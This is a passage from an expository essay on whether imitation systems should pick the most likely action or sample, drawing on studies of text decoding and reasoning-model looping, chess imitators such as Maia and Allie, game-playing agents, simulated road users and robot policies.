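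Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that a probability cut-off can guarantee that the sampler picks only words with some real chance of occurring. If the model never overestimates a word's probability by more than one percentage point, any word it gives more than 1% must be one people sometimes use. However, the cut-off can also remove good words.

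That drawback matters more for imitation than for readable prose. The office worker from the earlier example has a 2% chance of taking a break in any minute. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps only "carry on working", so the imitator never takes a break, just as under argmax.

Newer cut-offs can be even stricter. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, set the threshold at the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws agree. They report that their method works better at high temperatures than older ones, on reasoning problems and stories. But for the person who chooses tea 60% of the time and coffee 40%, the threshold is 0.52, so the rule discards coffee. With only two options, the rule is the same as argmax unless both are equally likely.

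Holtzman and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a test that combines human ratings with a statistical comparison to human text. Methods with a cut-off give most words no chance, so they scored nearly zero even though people liked their output. The researchers had to mix the full distribution back in, with a weight of 10%, before nucleus sampling got the top score of 0.97, compared with 0.67 for full sampling.

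### Problems with one right answer

Holtzman and colleagues' criticism concerns open-ended writing. They consider repetition and blandness less of a problem in translation and summarising, because the input largely determines the output. Greedy decoding seems even better suited to questions with one short right answer, since the likeliest answer is the best guess and the answers don't need to vary.

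Reasoning models complicate this because they write out their working before they answer, so even a maths problem with one right answer can involve thousands of tokens of fairly free writing. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from an American high-school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

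With greedy decoding, every reasoning model tested looped on some of the problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped 76% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped 37% of the time. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses (51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest). Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Some ordinary chat models hardly looped, though reasoning models from the same families looped a lot.

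OpenThinker3 was trained on the output of a larger model, QwQ-32B, which looped only 4% of the time. If it had learned to copy QwQ-32B perfectly, it would have looped about as often, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of the looping.

They give an example of how such an error can ruin argmax. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. Greedy decoding from the teacher always takes the right step. Now suppose the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the right one. Training then spreads the 70% evenly, at 14% per step, while going back keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding from the student goes back every time. In general, if the easy action has probability $p$ and the student can't distinguish between $n$ harder ones, greedy decoding gets stuck when

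$$p>\frac{1-p}{n}$$

Pipis and colleagues trained a small Transformer on a path-finding puzzle with these numbers. Greedy decoding reached the goal 5.5% of the time, while guessing would have reached it 20% of the time. Argmax only requires the best action to be ranked first, and the student no longer ranks it first.

A higher temperature stops the student looping but doesn't correct its mistaken preference for the wrong step. In a version of the puzzle where the teacher also explored wrong turnings, the student's answers at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, against 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Raising it works better when the student's errors are small. In another puzzle, five options were equally good, but the student slightly favoured the same one or two each time. Greedy decoding kept retrying those and succeeded 44% of the time,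 while sampling succeeded about 99% of the time.

Developers' advice is consistent with these results. Pipis and colleagues say that most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives the usual range as 0.6 to 1. This range is much closer to sampling than to argmax, though models often also exclude rare tokens by default. The models in these tests had at most 32 billion parameters and are now more than a year old, so the largest current systems may loop much less.

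### Training on human preferences

Most chatbots are not pure imitators, because developers train them further on people's preferences between answers. Tan and colleagues (the group behind the bound on typical sets, not the p-less team) studied how this changes the relation between probability and quality. A reward model, itself trained on human preferences, gives each text a score $r(y)$. If $p$ is the language model before preference training, the ideal result of the training is

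$$q_+(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ gives the score more weight. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log q_+(y)=\log p(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\text{constant}$$

The earlier bound implies that the left-hand side averages close to a fixed value in nearly every large collection of texts sampled from $q_+$. The average log-probability under the original model therefore trades off with the average score.

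They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using 1,000 prompts and 25 combinations of temperature and cut-off. Collections of answers with a higher average log-probability tended to have a lower average score (correlation −0.93), although more probable individual answers tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.38). Raising the temperature lowered the probability and raised the score.

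The proof applies to samples from one fixed model, but most of the spread in the experiment presumably came from changing the temperature and cut-off. The −0.93 is therefore better read as an empirical result than as confirmation of the theorem. The scores also came from a reward model and may differ from those readers would give.

For imitation, the formula matters more than the correlation. Even if $p$ were a perfect model of how people write, sampling from $q_+$ would produce too much of whatever the reward model scores highly. Preference training also tends to reduce variety.

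### Whether text should resemble human text

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that resembling people is often the wrong goal. They object to fitting AI systems to observed human behaviour before deployment, and prefer to start from explicit principles, which they call prescriptive alignment. Samples of people are often unrepresentative, and people's preferences can change as they use the systems. People also fail to follow principles they accept, and a system that imitated them faithfully would do the same. For example, people agree that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, but in experiments they often violate this, especially when there are many options.

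The main example compares two decoding methods for GPT-2 XL, contrastive search and DoubleExp. Contrastive search chooses among the most likely tokens but penalises those that are too similar to the text so far. DoubleExp scores higher on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of machine text matches a collection of human text, by 87.2 to 82.8. Contrastive search scores higher on QText, which combines coherence with lack of repetition and makes no comparison to human text, by 89.7 to 82.2. Human raters also favoured contrastive search. Across three collections of text, 57% to 73% of them found it more coherent, and about 61% found it more fluent.

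So choosing the method with the better MAUVE score would have given readers text they liked less. This is a good reason not to rely on one measure of human-likeness, though the evidence comes from two methods and a model released in 2019.

The example is weaker as an argument for principles over observation. The raters' choices are also observed human behaviour, and Rodemann and colleagues use them to decide which measure was right. Decoding also happens after training, and at that stage they otherwise support learning from people's reactions. Meister and colleagues' raters put the human story first, or tied for first, 63% of the time, so readers don't generally dislike human writing.

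MAUVE scores a whole collection of texts, including its variety, while the raters judged texts individually. An imitator can do well on each text and still miss the overall distribution. For a writing assistant, the raters' judgments are probably the better guide, but a system meant to show how people would write has to match the whole range of human writing, including the parts that raters like less.

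## Chess played by the likeliest human move

Chess ratings let researchers measure whether an imitator plays better or worse than the people it copies. This comparison is harder for stories, because there is no agreed measure of how good a story is. Players on chess sites have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose, and a player rated 200 points above her opponent wins about 75% of the time. People played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, so researchers can train an imitator on players of one strength and check whether it plays at that strength. An imitator that always plays the most likely human move can be hundreds of points stronger than the players it was trained on.

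### Maia

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced Maia, the best-known chess imitator, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They sorted games from the chess site Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525, into bands 100 rating points wide. Then they trained one model for each of nine bands, using 12 million games per model. The lowest, Maia 1100, learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, and the highest, Maia 1900, from players rated 1900 to 1999.

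Unlike most chess programs, Maia chooses a move without looking ahead at what might follow. It takes the current position and the last six moves by each side, gives every legal move a probability, and picks the most probable one, which makes it a stepwise argmax imitator. Adding lookahead made it 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves.

They tested the models on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out openings and moves by players short of time. The Maias predicted 46% to 53% of the moves, and each did best on players near its own level. Stockfish, a leading chess engine built only to win, chose the human move 33% to 41% of the time. Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself, did so at most 46% of the time.

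Maia also plays on Lichess, where anyone can challenge it. The table shows ratings from the Lichess profiles of three Maia models. Blitz, rapid and classical games are successively slower, and Lichess rates each type separately.

| Model | Rating of its training players | Its own rating online |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1459 in blitz, 1578 in classical |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1662 in rapid |
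| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1644 in blitz, 1751 in rapid |

Maia 1100 is at least 260 points stronger than the people it learned from. The book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a similar, earlier figure for its blitz rating, 1487. Maia 1500's Lichess rating is only 60 to 160 points above its training players' ratings. Maia 1900 is weaker than its training players, by 150 to 250 points based on its Lichess rapid rating and by more based on its blitz rating.

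These ratings change from day to day, and the bots' opponents include other bots and people who chose to play a bot, so a difference of 50 points means little, but the pattern is too large to dismiss. The players Maia 1900 was trained on are rated 800 points above those Maia 1100 was trained on, and should score about 99% against them. In blitz, the two bots are only 185 points apart.

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) explains the extra strength by comparing Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. When Maia launched, its developers wrote that every version played above its training range, but this no longer appears to be true of Maia 1900.

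### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Suppose a position has one good move, which 40% of players find. The other 60% blunder in six ways, with 10% choosing each. An imitator with a perfect model of these players plays the good move every time under argmax, because no single blunder is as popular. If it samples, it blunders 60% of the time, as the players do.

Now suppose that the same 40% find the good move and the other 60% all fall for one trap. The sampler still blunders 60% of the time. The argmax imitator falls for the trap in every game. Lowering the temperature has opposite effects in the two positions:

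| Temperature | Chance of the good move with six different blunders | Chance of the good move with one trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sampling) | 40% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 73% | 31% |
| 1/4 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 (argmax) | 100% | 0% |

Argmax acts like a vote among the players in which the most popular move wins. This removes mistakes that are scattered over many moves, but when the most popular move is itself a mistake, argmax plays it every time.

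Argmax can choose a blunder that most players avoid. If two equally good moves attract 30% of players each and a blunder attracts the other 40%, argmax always blunders. The reasoning models that went back to the start failed in the same way, because the good options split the probability among them.

Over a whole game, removing scattered mistakes usually helps more than avoiding one trap. Suppose a player faces 30 decisions, with a 5% chance of a random slip in 29 of them and a 60% chance of falling into a trap in the other. She averages about two mistakes per game, in places that vary from game to game. Argmax always falls into the trap but makes no other mistakes, so it plays better than she does. It also behaves unlike her, because she avoids the trap in 40% of games and gets through the other 29 decisions without a slip in only about 23%.

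Real players make both kinds of mistake. When someone makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time, according to CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind it. No model could do this if weak players were just strong players who blundered at random. The argmax imitator repeats the mistakes that Maia predicts. In the other positions it plays a different move, though not necessarily a good one.

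McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained networks to predict mistakes directly, counting a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. From the board alone, their best network predicted whether an individual player was about to blunder with 67.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For positions that many people had faced, the best network did better at predicting whether more than a tenth of them had blundered, with 76.9% accuracy. Most of these common positions come from the start or end of a game, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, some positions evidently lead players in general to blunder, and a network can recognise them.

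Maia reproduces habits that are common among human players, as well as common mistakes. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia's moves with Leela's in positions where the two disagreed. Maia chose captures, checks and castling more often, which fits biases earlier research documented in people. It did not show the human tendency to overlook backward moves.

Argmax loses most of the difference between strong and weak players. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions, while each matches the people it learned from only a little over half the time. Presumably a large part of the difference between 1100-rated and 1900-rated players is how often they depart from the usual move, which argmax never does.

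### Surpassing the training players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the committee effect by changing the temperature. They trained three Transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models worked from the list of moves and were given neither the board nor the rules. They forfeited if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers rated each model at temperatures from 0.001 (almost argmax) to 1.5 by playing it against three levels of Stockfish.

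At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500 (about 1450 for the model trained on players rated up to 1000). They surpassed the players in their training data only at low temperatures. The third model did not surpass 1500 at any temperature.

A simple proof explains why sampling isn't enough. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally to the data for every position. A perfect model of the data then gives each move $y$ in position $x$ the players' average probability, and because expected reward is an average over moves, the sampler's expected reward $R$ is the players' average reward:

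$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i(y\mid x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

The players' average performance can't exceed the best player's. The proof assumes that the players contribute equally. If each player mostly supplied moves in positions she understood, even a sampler could be better overall than any of them.

Sampling at a low enough temperature outperforms the best player in the data exactly when argmax does. Edwin Zhang and colleagues prove that both outperform that player in two simple cases. In one, the data come from a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. In the other, the data come from several specialists who each play perfectly in their own kind of position and at random elsewhere.

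Suppose five specialists are each expert in a different fifth of all positions and choose at random elsewhere, and each position has 30 legal moves, one of them best. Each specialist finds the best move about 23% of the time, and so does the sampler. But in every position the best move has a probability of 23% and each alternative has less than 3%, so argmax is right every time. It combines knowledge that no single specialist had in full. All of that knowledge was already in the data, and the researchers stress that their results are not evidence of a model finding ideas beyond its human experts.

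They also looked at where the improvement came from. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 played 100 games at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish. They took positions from these games and used a stronger Stockfish analysis to compare the moves that the model would choose at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves that were Stockfish's first choice | Moves among Stockfish's top five |
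|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Near-argmax play raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but the gain was uneven. In most positions the temperature made little difference, while in a few the gain was more than five points. We would expect this pattern if the sampler plays reasonably until a single blunder loses the game.

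The researchers suggest that the third model failed because its training players were not varied enough. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found the most variety in the data with the 1000 cap and the least in the data with the 1500 cap. Maia's ratings fit this explanation, since its extra strength shrinks and then disappears as the training players get better.

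I would treat this as likely but unproven.

The measure covers only positions that recur, mostly in openings and endings, and it counts variety among equally good moves the same as variety among blunders. Two models whose caps were 300 points apart reached about the same rating, so 1500 may be near the limit for a small network whose input doesn't include the board.

### Later imitators, and one that samples

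Most later work has tried to predict human moves more accurately. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate models with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. On the original Maia test positions, its most likely move matched the human move 53.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the best of three original Maias.

The reported perplexity fell from 4.67 to 4.07. It is a better guide to sampling than accuracy is, because it depends on the probability the model gave to each move the person played, including unusual ones.

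In 27% of positions, Maia-2 assigns the correct move a probability that rises steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original Maias. Yet changing the player's rating changes the model's likeliest move in at most 22% of positions. Under argmax, a gradual improvement appears either as a sudden switch at one rating or not at all.

Tang and colleagues randomly assigned Lichess players to Maia or Maia-2 and counted rematch requests. The rematch rate was 40.3% for Maia and 41.2% for Maia-2. The rematch rate measures whether people enjoyed the game, which is only loosely related to whether the bot seemed human.

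*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) compared sampling with argmax in games against people. Its system, Allie, is a Transformer trained on 91 million blitz games and can imitate players of any chosen rating. Five systems, including the original Maia, played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The table shows how well three versions of Allie performed against weak and strong opponents.

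| Version of Allie | Rating it imitated | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | The opponent's | 1134 | 2136 |
| Argmax | 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Adaptive search | The opponent's | 1196 | 2528 |

Against 1100-rated players, the sampler played at almost exactly the right strength. The argmax version was far stronger, but it imitated 2500-rated players throughout, so that column can't show how much of the difference argmax caused. The last column is a fairer comparison because both versions imitated players of about the same strength. Argmax gained 124 points there, although each figure is probably based on a couple of hundred games or fewer.

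The sampler's weakness against strong players is more surprising. Samples from a perfect model of 2500-rated players would play at 2500, but Allie's fell more than 350 points short. Yiming Zhang and colleagues report that the sampler blundered in ways that strong players don't. A small error in the model is enough to cause this. If the model gives a 1% probability to blunders that experts never make, a sampler will play at least one in about a third of 40-move games. Weak players blunder often anyway, so the same error would hardly affect a sampler imitating them.

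Argmax removed some of these blunders but still played 240 points below its strongest opponents, presumably because strong players think several moves ahead. The adaptive search version does some of this by searching ahead from the moves to which Allie assigns high probability, and it searches further where a person would think longer. This brought it within 30 points of its strongest opponents without making it worse at predicting their moves.

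The researchers measured Allie's human-likeness in several ways. Its likeliest move matched the human move 55.7% of the time. This figure describes argmax, although the basic version of Allie sampled its moves online. Its predictions of how long people would think correlated fairly well with the real times (0.70). It resigned in 86% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on.

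Several players said playing the bot felt like playing a person, while others complained of blunders late in the game. All of them knew they were facing a bot, so the researchers recommend a blind test.

Maia-3 is the most accurate successor so far. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Chessformer* on the same positions as Allie, and it matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. They judged its human-likeness by this measure alone, which rewards argmax over sampling. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which uses much simpler models for seven skill levels, also relies on prediction accuracy.

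No model will get close to 100% accuracy, because people with the same rating play differently and the same person may choose a different move on another day. Researchers can reduce the first problem by modelling individuals. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes training Maia further on the games of single players, which in its tuning experiments raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points over the nearest standard Maia. According to *Matilda* (2026), a later system called Maia4All can model a player from about 20 games.

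Argmax applied to a model of one player would still remove her occasional mistakes and keep her habitual ones. Argmax applied to a model of a whole rating band instead reproduces the mistakes most common among thousands of players.

### Playing the same bot twice

A rating mostly reflects games against opponents who haven't studied the player. An argmax imitator does worse against someone who has. If she beats it once and then repeats her moves, it will repeat its own, and she will win again. A sampler with a 50% chance of repeating each move would repeat its first ten moves in about one of every 1,000 games.

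A player on the Lichess forum told Maia's developers that the bots always played the same openings, and sometimes almost the same game until he deviated. He suggested that the bots choose their openings at random.

Sampling only the opening moves reduces repetition only a little. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a set of Lichess bots that sampled their first five moves and then always played the most likely move. Their games, all against other bots, still often became repetitive after the opening.

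An opponent can also look for traps. Argmax always falls for a trap that catches 60% of people, but never for one that catches 35% if 40% find the right reply. The sampler falls for each as often as people do. Argmax may do better against opponents who don't know the bot, because it avoids the second kind of trap and all the scattered blunders. But an opponent who knows the bot needs only one trap of the first kind, and she can steer the game towards it because she can predict the bot's replies.

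A chess program that made no mistakes could play the same way in every game and never lose to a better-prepared opponent, so predictability alone is not a weakness in chess. In rock-paper-scissors, predictability alone is enough to make a player lose. A person who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each is hard to beat consistently, but her argmax imitator plays rock every time and loses every game to an opponent who plays paper.

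## Video games, driving and robots that repeat the commonest action

In chess the opponent replies to every move, so even a very predictable player soon faces a new position. But a game character or robot can face the same situation repeatedly, because what it sees next depends on what it has just done. Engineers call this closed-loop control. If the imitator always responds to a situation in the same way, it may never leave it.

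Suppose that in a game where players often pause, a player who is standing still does nothing in the next step with probability 0.6, and moves left or right with probability 0.2 each. Even with a perfect model of these probabilities, the argmax imitator stands still forever, because it does nothing, sees the same picture and does nothing again. With the same model, the sampler has a 40% chance of moving at each step and moves after 2.5 steps on average, as the player does.

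A low temperature is nearly as bad. Doing nothing is three times as likely as either move, so the average wait in steps is

$$\frac{3^{1/\tau}+2}{2}$$

This gives 2.5 steps at a temperature of 1, 5.5 at 0.5 and 41.5 at 0.25. At 0.1 it gives about 29,500 steps, or half an hour for an imitator that acts 16 times a second.

### Going back and forth in a maze

An argmax imitator can also get stuck in a loop. If its most likely action in one cell of a maze is to go right, and its most likely action in the next cell is to go left, it moves back and forth between the two forever.

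*Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2020) uses demonstrations that record where an expert went but not which actions it took. One network predicts the missing actions and a second learns to imitate them. The second network then plays, the first learns from the results, and the cycle repeats. An earlier version of this method used argmax for both networks, whereas Gavenski and colleagues sampled from both. They also changed which past runs the first network learned from, and added attention, a component that relates distant parts of an image.

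The table gives the results on 10-by-10 mazes, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Changes to the earlier method | Score |
|---|---|
| None (argmax) | −0.416 |
| Sampled actions | 0.734 |
| Better choice of past runs | 0.534 |
| Attention | −0.415 |
| Sampled actions and better choice of runs | 0.943 |
| Attention and better choice of runs | 0.367 |
| Sampled actions and attention | −0.407 |
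| All three | 1.000 |

The argmax version did worse than random moves, and sampling helped more than either of the other changes alone. Adding attention on top of the better choice of runs made the model more accurate at predicting single actions but lowered its score from 0.534 to 0.367. The model now gave its top choices higher probability, and it went back and forth more often.

Sampling changed the training data as well as the play, so this isn't a clean test of the two rules. Sampling barely helped the version that had attention but not the better choice of runs. The expert presumably didn't go back and forth, so these loops come from errors in the model, much as the reasoning models' loops did.

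### Counter-Strike with both rules at once

Sampling has its own problems when an imitator acts many times a second. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent to play Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a first-person shooter. The agent learned from 95 hours of play on public servers and then from about three hours of play by one strong player. It acts 16 times a second.

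When Pearce and Zhu sampled the movement keys and the mouse, the motion looked jerky and unnatural, so they used argmax for both. They still sampled firing, jumping and reloading, because the probability of each in any one frame is seldom above 50% and an argmax agent would hardly ever have fired a shot.

The jerkiness may come from choosing key presses independently in each frame. A player who runs forward 70% of the time holds the key down for seconds at a stretch. If the model gives the key a 70% probability in every frame, a sampler holds it down for the right share of frames but, at 16 frames per second, presses or releases it nearly seven times a second ($16\times2\times0.7\times0.3$). A model that took into account that the key was already down would put nearly all its probability on keeping it there, so its samples would be smooth. Pearce and Zhu's network has some memory of earlier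 frames, but its only input is the screen image, so it isn't given its earlier key presses.

Against the game's medium-difficulty bots, the finished agent scored 3.72 kills a minute, compared with 3.51 for a casual gamer and 7.80 for a strong player. Pearce and Zhu also compared where on the map the agent and people spent their time, using a distance that is 0 for identical patterns. The version trained only on public games was 0.447 from the public players, while the built-in bots were 0.624 from them. The finished agent was 0.349 from the strong player's data but 0.941 from the public players, so it resembled one person rather than people in general.

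The agent got stuck about once every ten minutes. An earlier version, which had no memory beyond a few recent frames, often got stuck in doorways and corners. Pearce and Zhu seem to have chosen between argmax and sampling by how the motion looked, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice changes the score.

### Averaging, choosing and sampling

Actions such as a steering angle are continuous, and engineers often train a network to output a single number with the smallest squared error. The best such number is the average of what people do:

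$$\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat a)^2\mid h\big]=\mathbb{E}[a\mid h]$$

A third rule is to take the average action, which can be something that no demonstrator ever did. If half of all drivers pass one metre to the left of a post and half pass one metre to the right, the average path hits the post. Steering at the post has an average squared error of 1, while steering to either side has an average of 2, so training to minimise squared error leads to the collision. Argmax always picks the same side, and a sampler picks each side half the time. Pearce and Zhu had this problem in early experiments, when their agent faced two paths and aimed between them. They replaced the continuous mouse movement with 19 horizontal and 13 vertical options.

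Splitting an action into separate parts can cause a similar problem. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both problems with a claw machine game, where the imitator sees the toys from above and picks a point to grab. If one toy is at the top left and another at the bottom right, averaging sends the claw to the gap between them. Sampling the horizontal and vertical positions separately sends it to an empty corner half the time.

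Pearce and colleagues used diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a complete action. They tested the models on 566 demonstrations in which people controlled a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Each person did four of seven possible tasks, such as opening a microwave, and the data contain 25 different sequences of tasks.

"Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models" compares several ways of choosing an action. One takes a single sample. Another, Diffusion-X, refines the sample for extra steps, which moves it towards more probable actions. Diffusion-KDE draws several samples, estimates how probable each one is and takes the most probable, so it is the closest to argmax. The table compares these methods with averaging, all using the same type of network. A smaller distance means the behaviour was closer to people's.

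| Rule | Runs that completed four tasks | Distance from human timing | Distance from human states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 69% | 5.85 | 0.397 |
| One sample | 77% | 4.11 | 0.340 |
| Diffusion-X | 88% | 4.65 | 0.365 |
| Diffusion-KDE | 89% | 5.28 | 0.418 |

Diffusion-KDE, which takes the most probable of several samples, completed the most tasks, but it matched people's timing and states (the positions of the arm and the objects) less well than single samples did. People completed four tasks 98% of the time, so part of the shortfall with single samples was a failure to imitate people as well as a failure to complete tasks. Pearce and colleagues also say that Diffusion-KDE tends to repeat a smaller number of task sequences. The evidence for that is weaker, because with this network Diffusion-KDE was about as far from the human mix of sequences (1.31) as single samples were (1.35).

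Image generators have a setting called guidance that makes a picture fit its description more closely. When used to choose a robot's actions, guidance favours those that are distinctive of the current situation, and these can be unusual. In the kitchen, the strongest guidance reduced the share of runs with four completed tasks from 63% to 8%. The robot also began with the bottom burner in 25% of runs, compared with 10% for people.

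In a Counter-Strike aiming exercise, Diffusion-X scored 24.0, against 19.0 for single samples. Its actions over one-second stretches were also closer to the human player's (a distance of 24.5 against 29.5). So removing a sampler's least probable actions can make its output more humanlike, as nucleus sampling did for text. Neither method came close to the player, who scored 36.5 and whose own play had a distance of 0.57.

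### Newer game agents

More data doesn't stop models from standing still too often. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of online videos for *NitroGen*, in which a picture of the player's controller shows which buttons are pressed. A model trained on all of it predicted "do nothing" too often. VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent, had the same problem. It learned mostly from videos with no record of the controls, so a separate network filled in the missing actions (*Pixels to Play*, 2025).

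Magne and colleagues kept only the segments in which the player acted in at least half of the time steps. This left 55% of the data, or about 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

Such a filter changes the behaviour being imitated. The player who does nothing 60% of the time might rest for half the time and play for the other half, with only 20% of her steps idle while she plays. The filter keeps only the active half, where doing nothing is no longer the most likely action. Argmax imitation would then keep moving and never pause, though the real player pauses often.

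NitroGen samples 16 actions at a time. Magne and colleagues found that this gave more consistent play than generating actions one by one. The model can complete some tasks in a wide range of games without further training. The evaluation measured how many tasks it completed, not whether its play looked human.

Language models can get stuck in games too, although they haven't learned from recorded play in this way. *GPTNT* (2026) tests pairs of them on a game where they have to defuse a bomb together. In early trials at temperatures of 0.3 or below, the models kept repeating useless thoughts and actions. The researchers settled on a temperature of 0.6.

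### Simulated road users

Developers of self-driving cars test them in simulated traffic, where the other road users have to react to the car. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) introduced a public competition, run by the self-driving company Waymo, to build these simulated road users. It defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour.

Each entry starts from about a second of recorded traffic and must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), the winning entry in the first year, describes the main score as a combination of measures of how road users move, interact and keep to the map.

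The recording contains only one future for each scene, but others were possible. If 70% of drivers go straight on at a junction and 30% turn, a score that counts correct guesses favours a simulator in which everyone goes straight on. A score that averages the logarithm of the probability given to what really happened does not. If the simulator sends a share $q$ of drivers straight on, its expected score is

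$$0.7\log q+0.3\log(1-q)$$

This is highest at $q=0.7$, where it is −0.61. At $q=0.99$ it falls to −1.39, and at $q=1$ it is minus infinity, because the simulator assigns zero probability to something that happens 30% of the time.

Simulated drivers that always took the most likely action would make the roads look safer than they are. Suppose 1 driver in 50 pulls out in front of an oncoming car. In 1,000 such encounters, sampled drivers would pull out about 20 times and argmax drivers never would, so a test with argmax drivers would not show how the self-driving car handles this. With argmax drivers, the 32 simulations of a scene would also be identical unless something else varied.

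Argmax imitation could also bring traffic to a standstill. If two drivers reach a junction together and each has a 5% chance of setting off in any tenth of a second, argmax makes both wait forever, because waiting is always the more likely action. With sampling, at least one sets off after about a second on average, and both set off in the same tenth of a second only about 3% of the time.

A developer testing a self-driving car in simulation may need sampled imitation for the surrounding traffic, so that simulated drivers make mistakes, such as pulling out in front of others, as often as people do. The car itself should make as few mistakes as possible, so it may need a quite different method.

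### Robots that do as well without sampling

Much recent work on robots avoids sampling with very little loss in performance. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of policy on 28 common tests of imitation, mostly robot manipulation. One kind uses flow models, which, like diffusion models, turn random noise into an action. The other predicts an average action. Pan and colleagues used the same networks for both kinds, because earlier comparisons had often used different ones. The flow models were more than 5% better on only a handful of tests, mainly those that need great precision.

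They also ran the same flow models with random noise, with the noise set to zero, and with the actions from 64 random draws averaged. Zero noise gives the same action every time in the same situation, though it isn't exactly argmax. The Push-T task is to push a T-shaped block into place, and the Tool-Hang task is to insert and hang parts precisely.

| Task | Random noise | Zero noise | Average of 64 draws |
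|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 80% | 78% | 76% |

In 1,000 runs of the kitchen task, the deterministic policies even completed the tasks in about as many different orders as the sampled ones. Pan and colleagues explain that the robot observes so many details that the demonstrations rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same situation. A deterministic policy can therefore switch from one task to another when the situation differs only slightly.

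They conclude that the flow models' advantage doesn't come from capturing variety in the demonstrations, but one of their own experiments makes me less sure. On the original human demonstrations, flow models succeeded 78% of the time and averaging models 58%. When they replaced the people with a deterministic demonstrator, the figures were 72% and 64%. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variety may explain a fair part of the advantage on the hardest tasks.

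Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, looked for this variety in the demonstrations themselves by estimating how many distinct courses of action people took from similar situations. On five standard sets of simulated tasks, including Push-T and Kitchen, the average was between 1.0 and 1.23. Averaging the demonstrated actions does little harm in these tasks because people usually took only one course of action.

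They then recorded demonstrations for a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. For these demonstrations, the estimate was about 2.3 over longer stretches of action. Averaging succeeded 0% of the time, while another policy that had learned only one way succeeded 85% of the time. So the robot had to commit to one grasp but didn't need to reproduce both.

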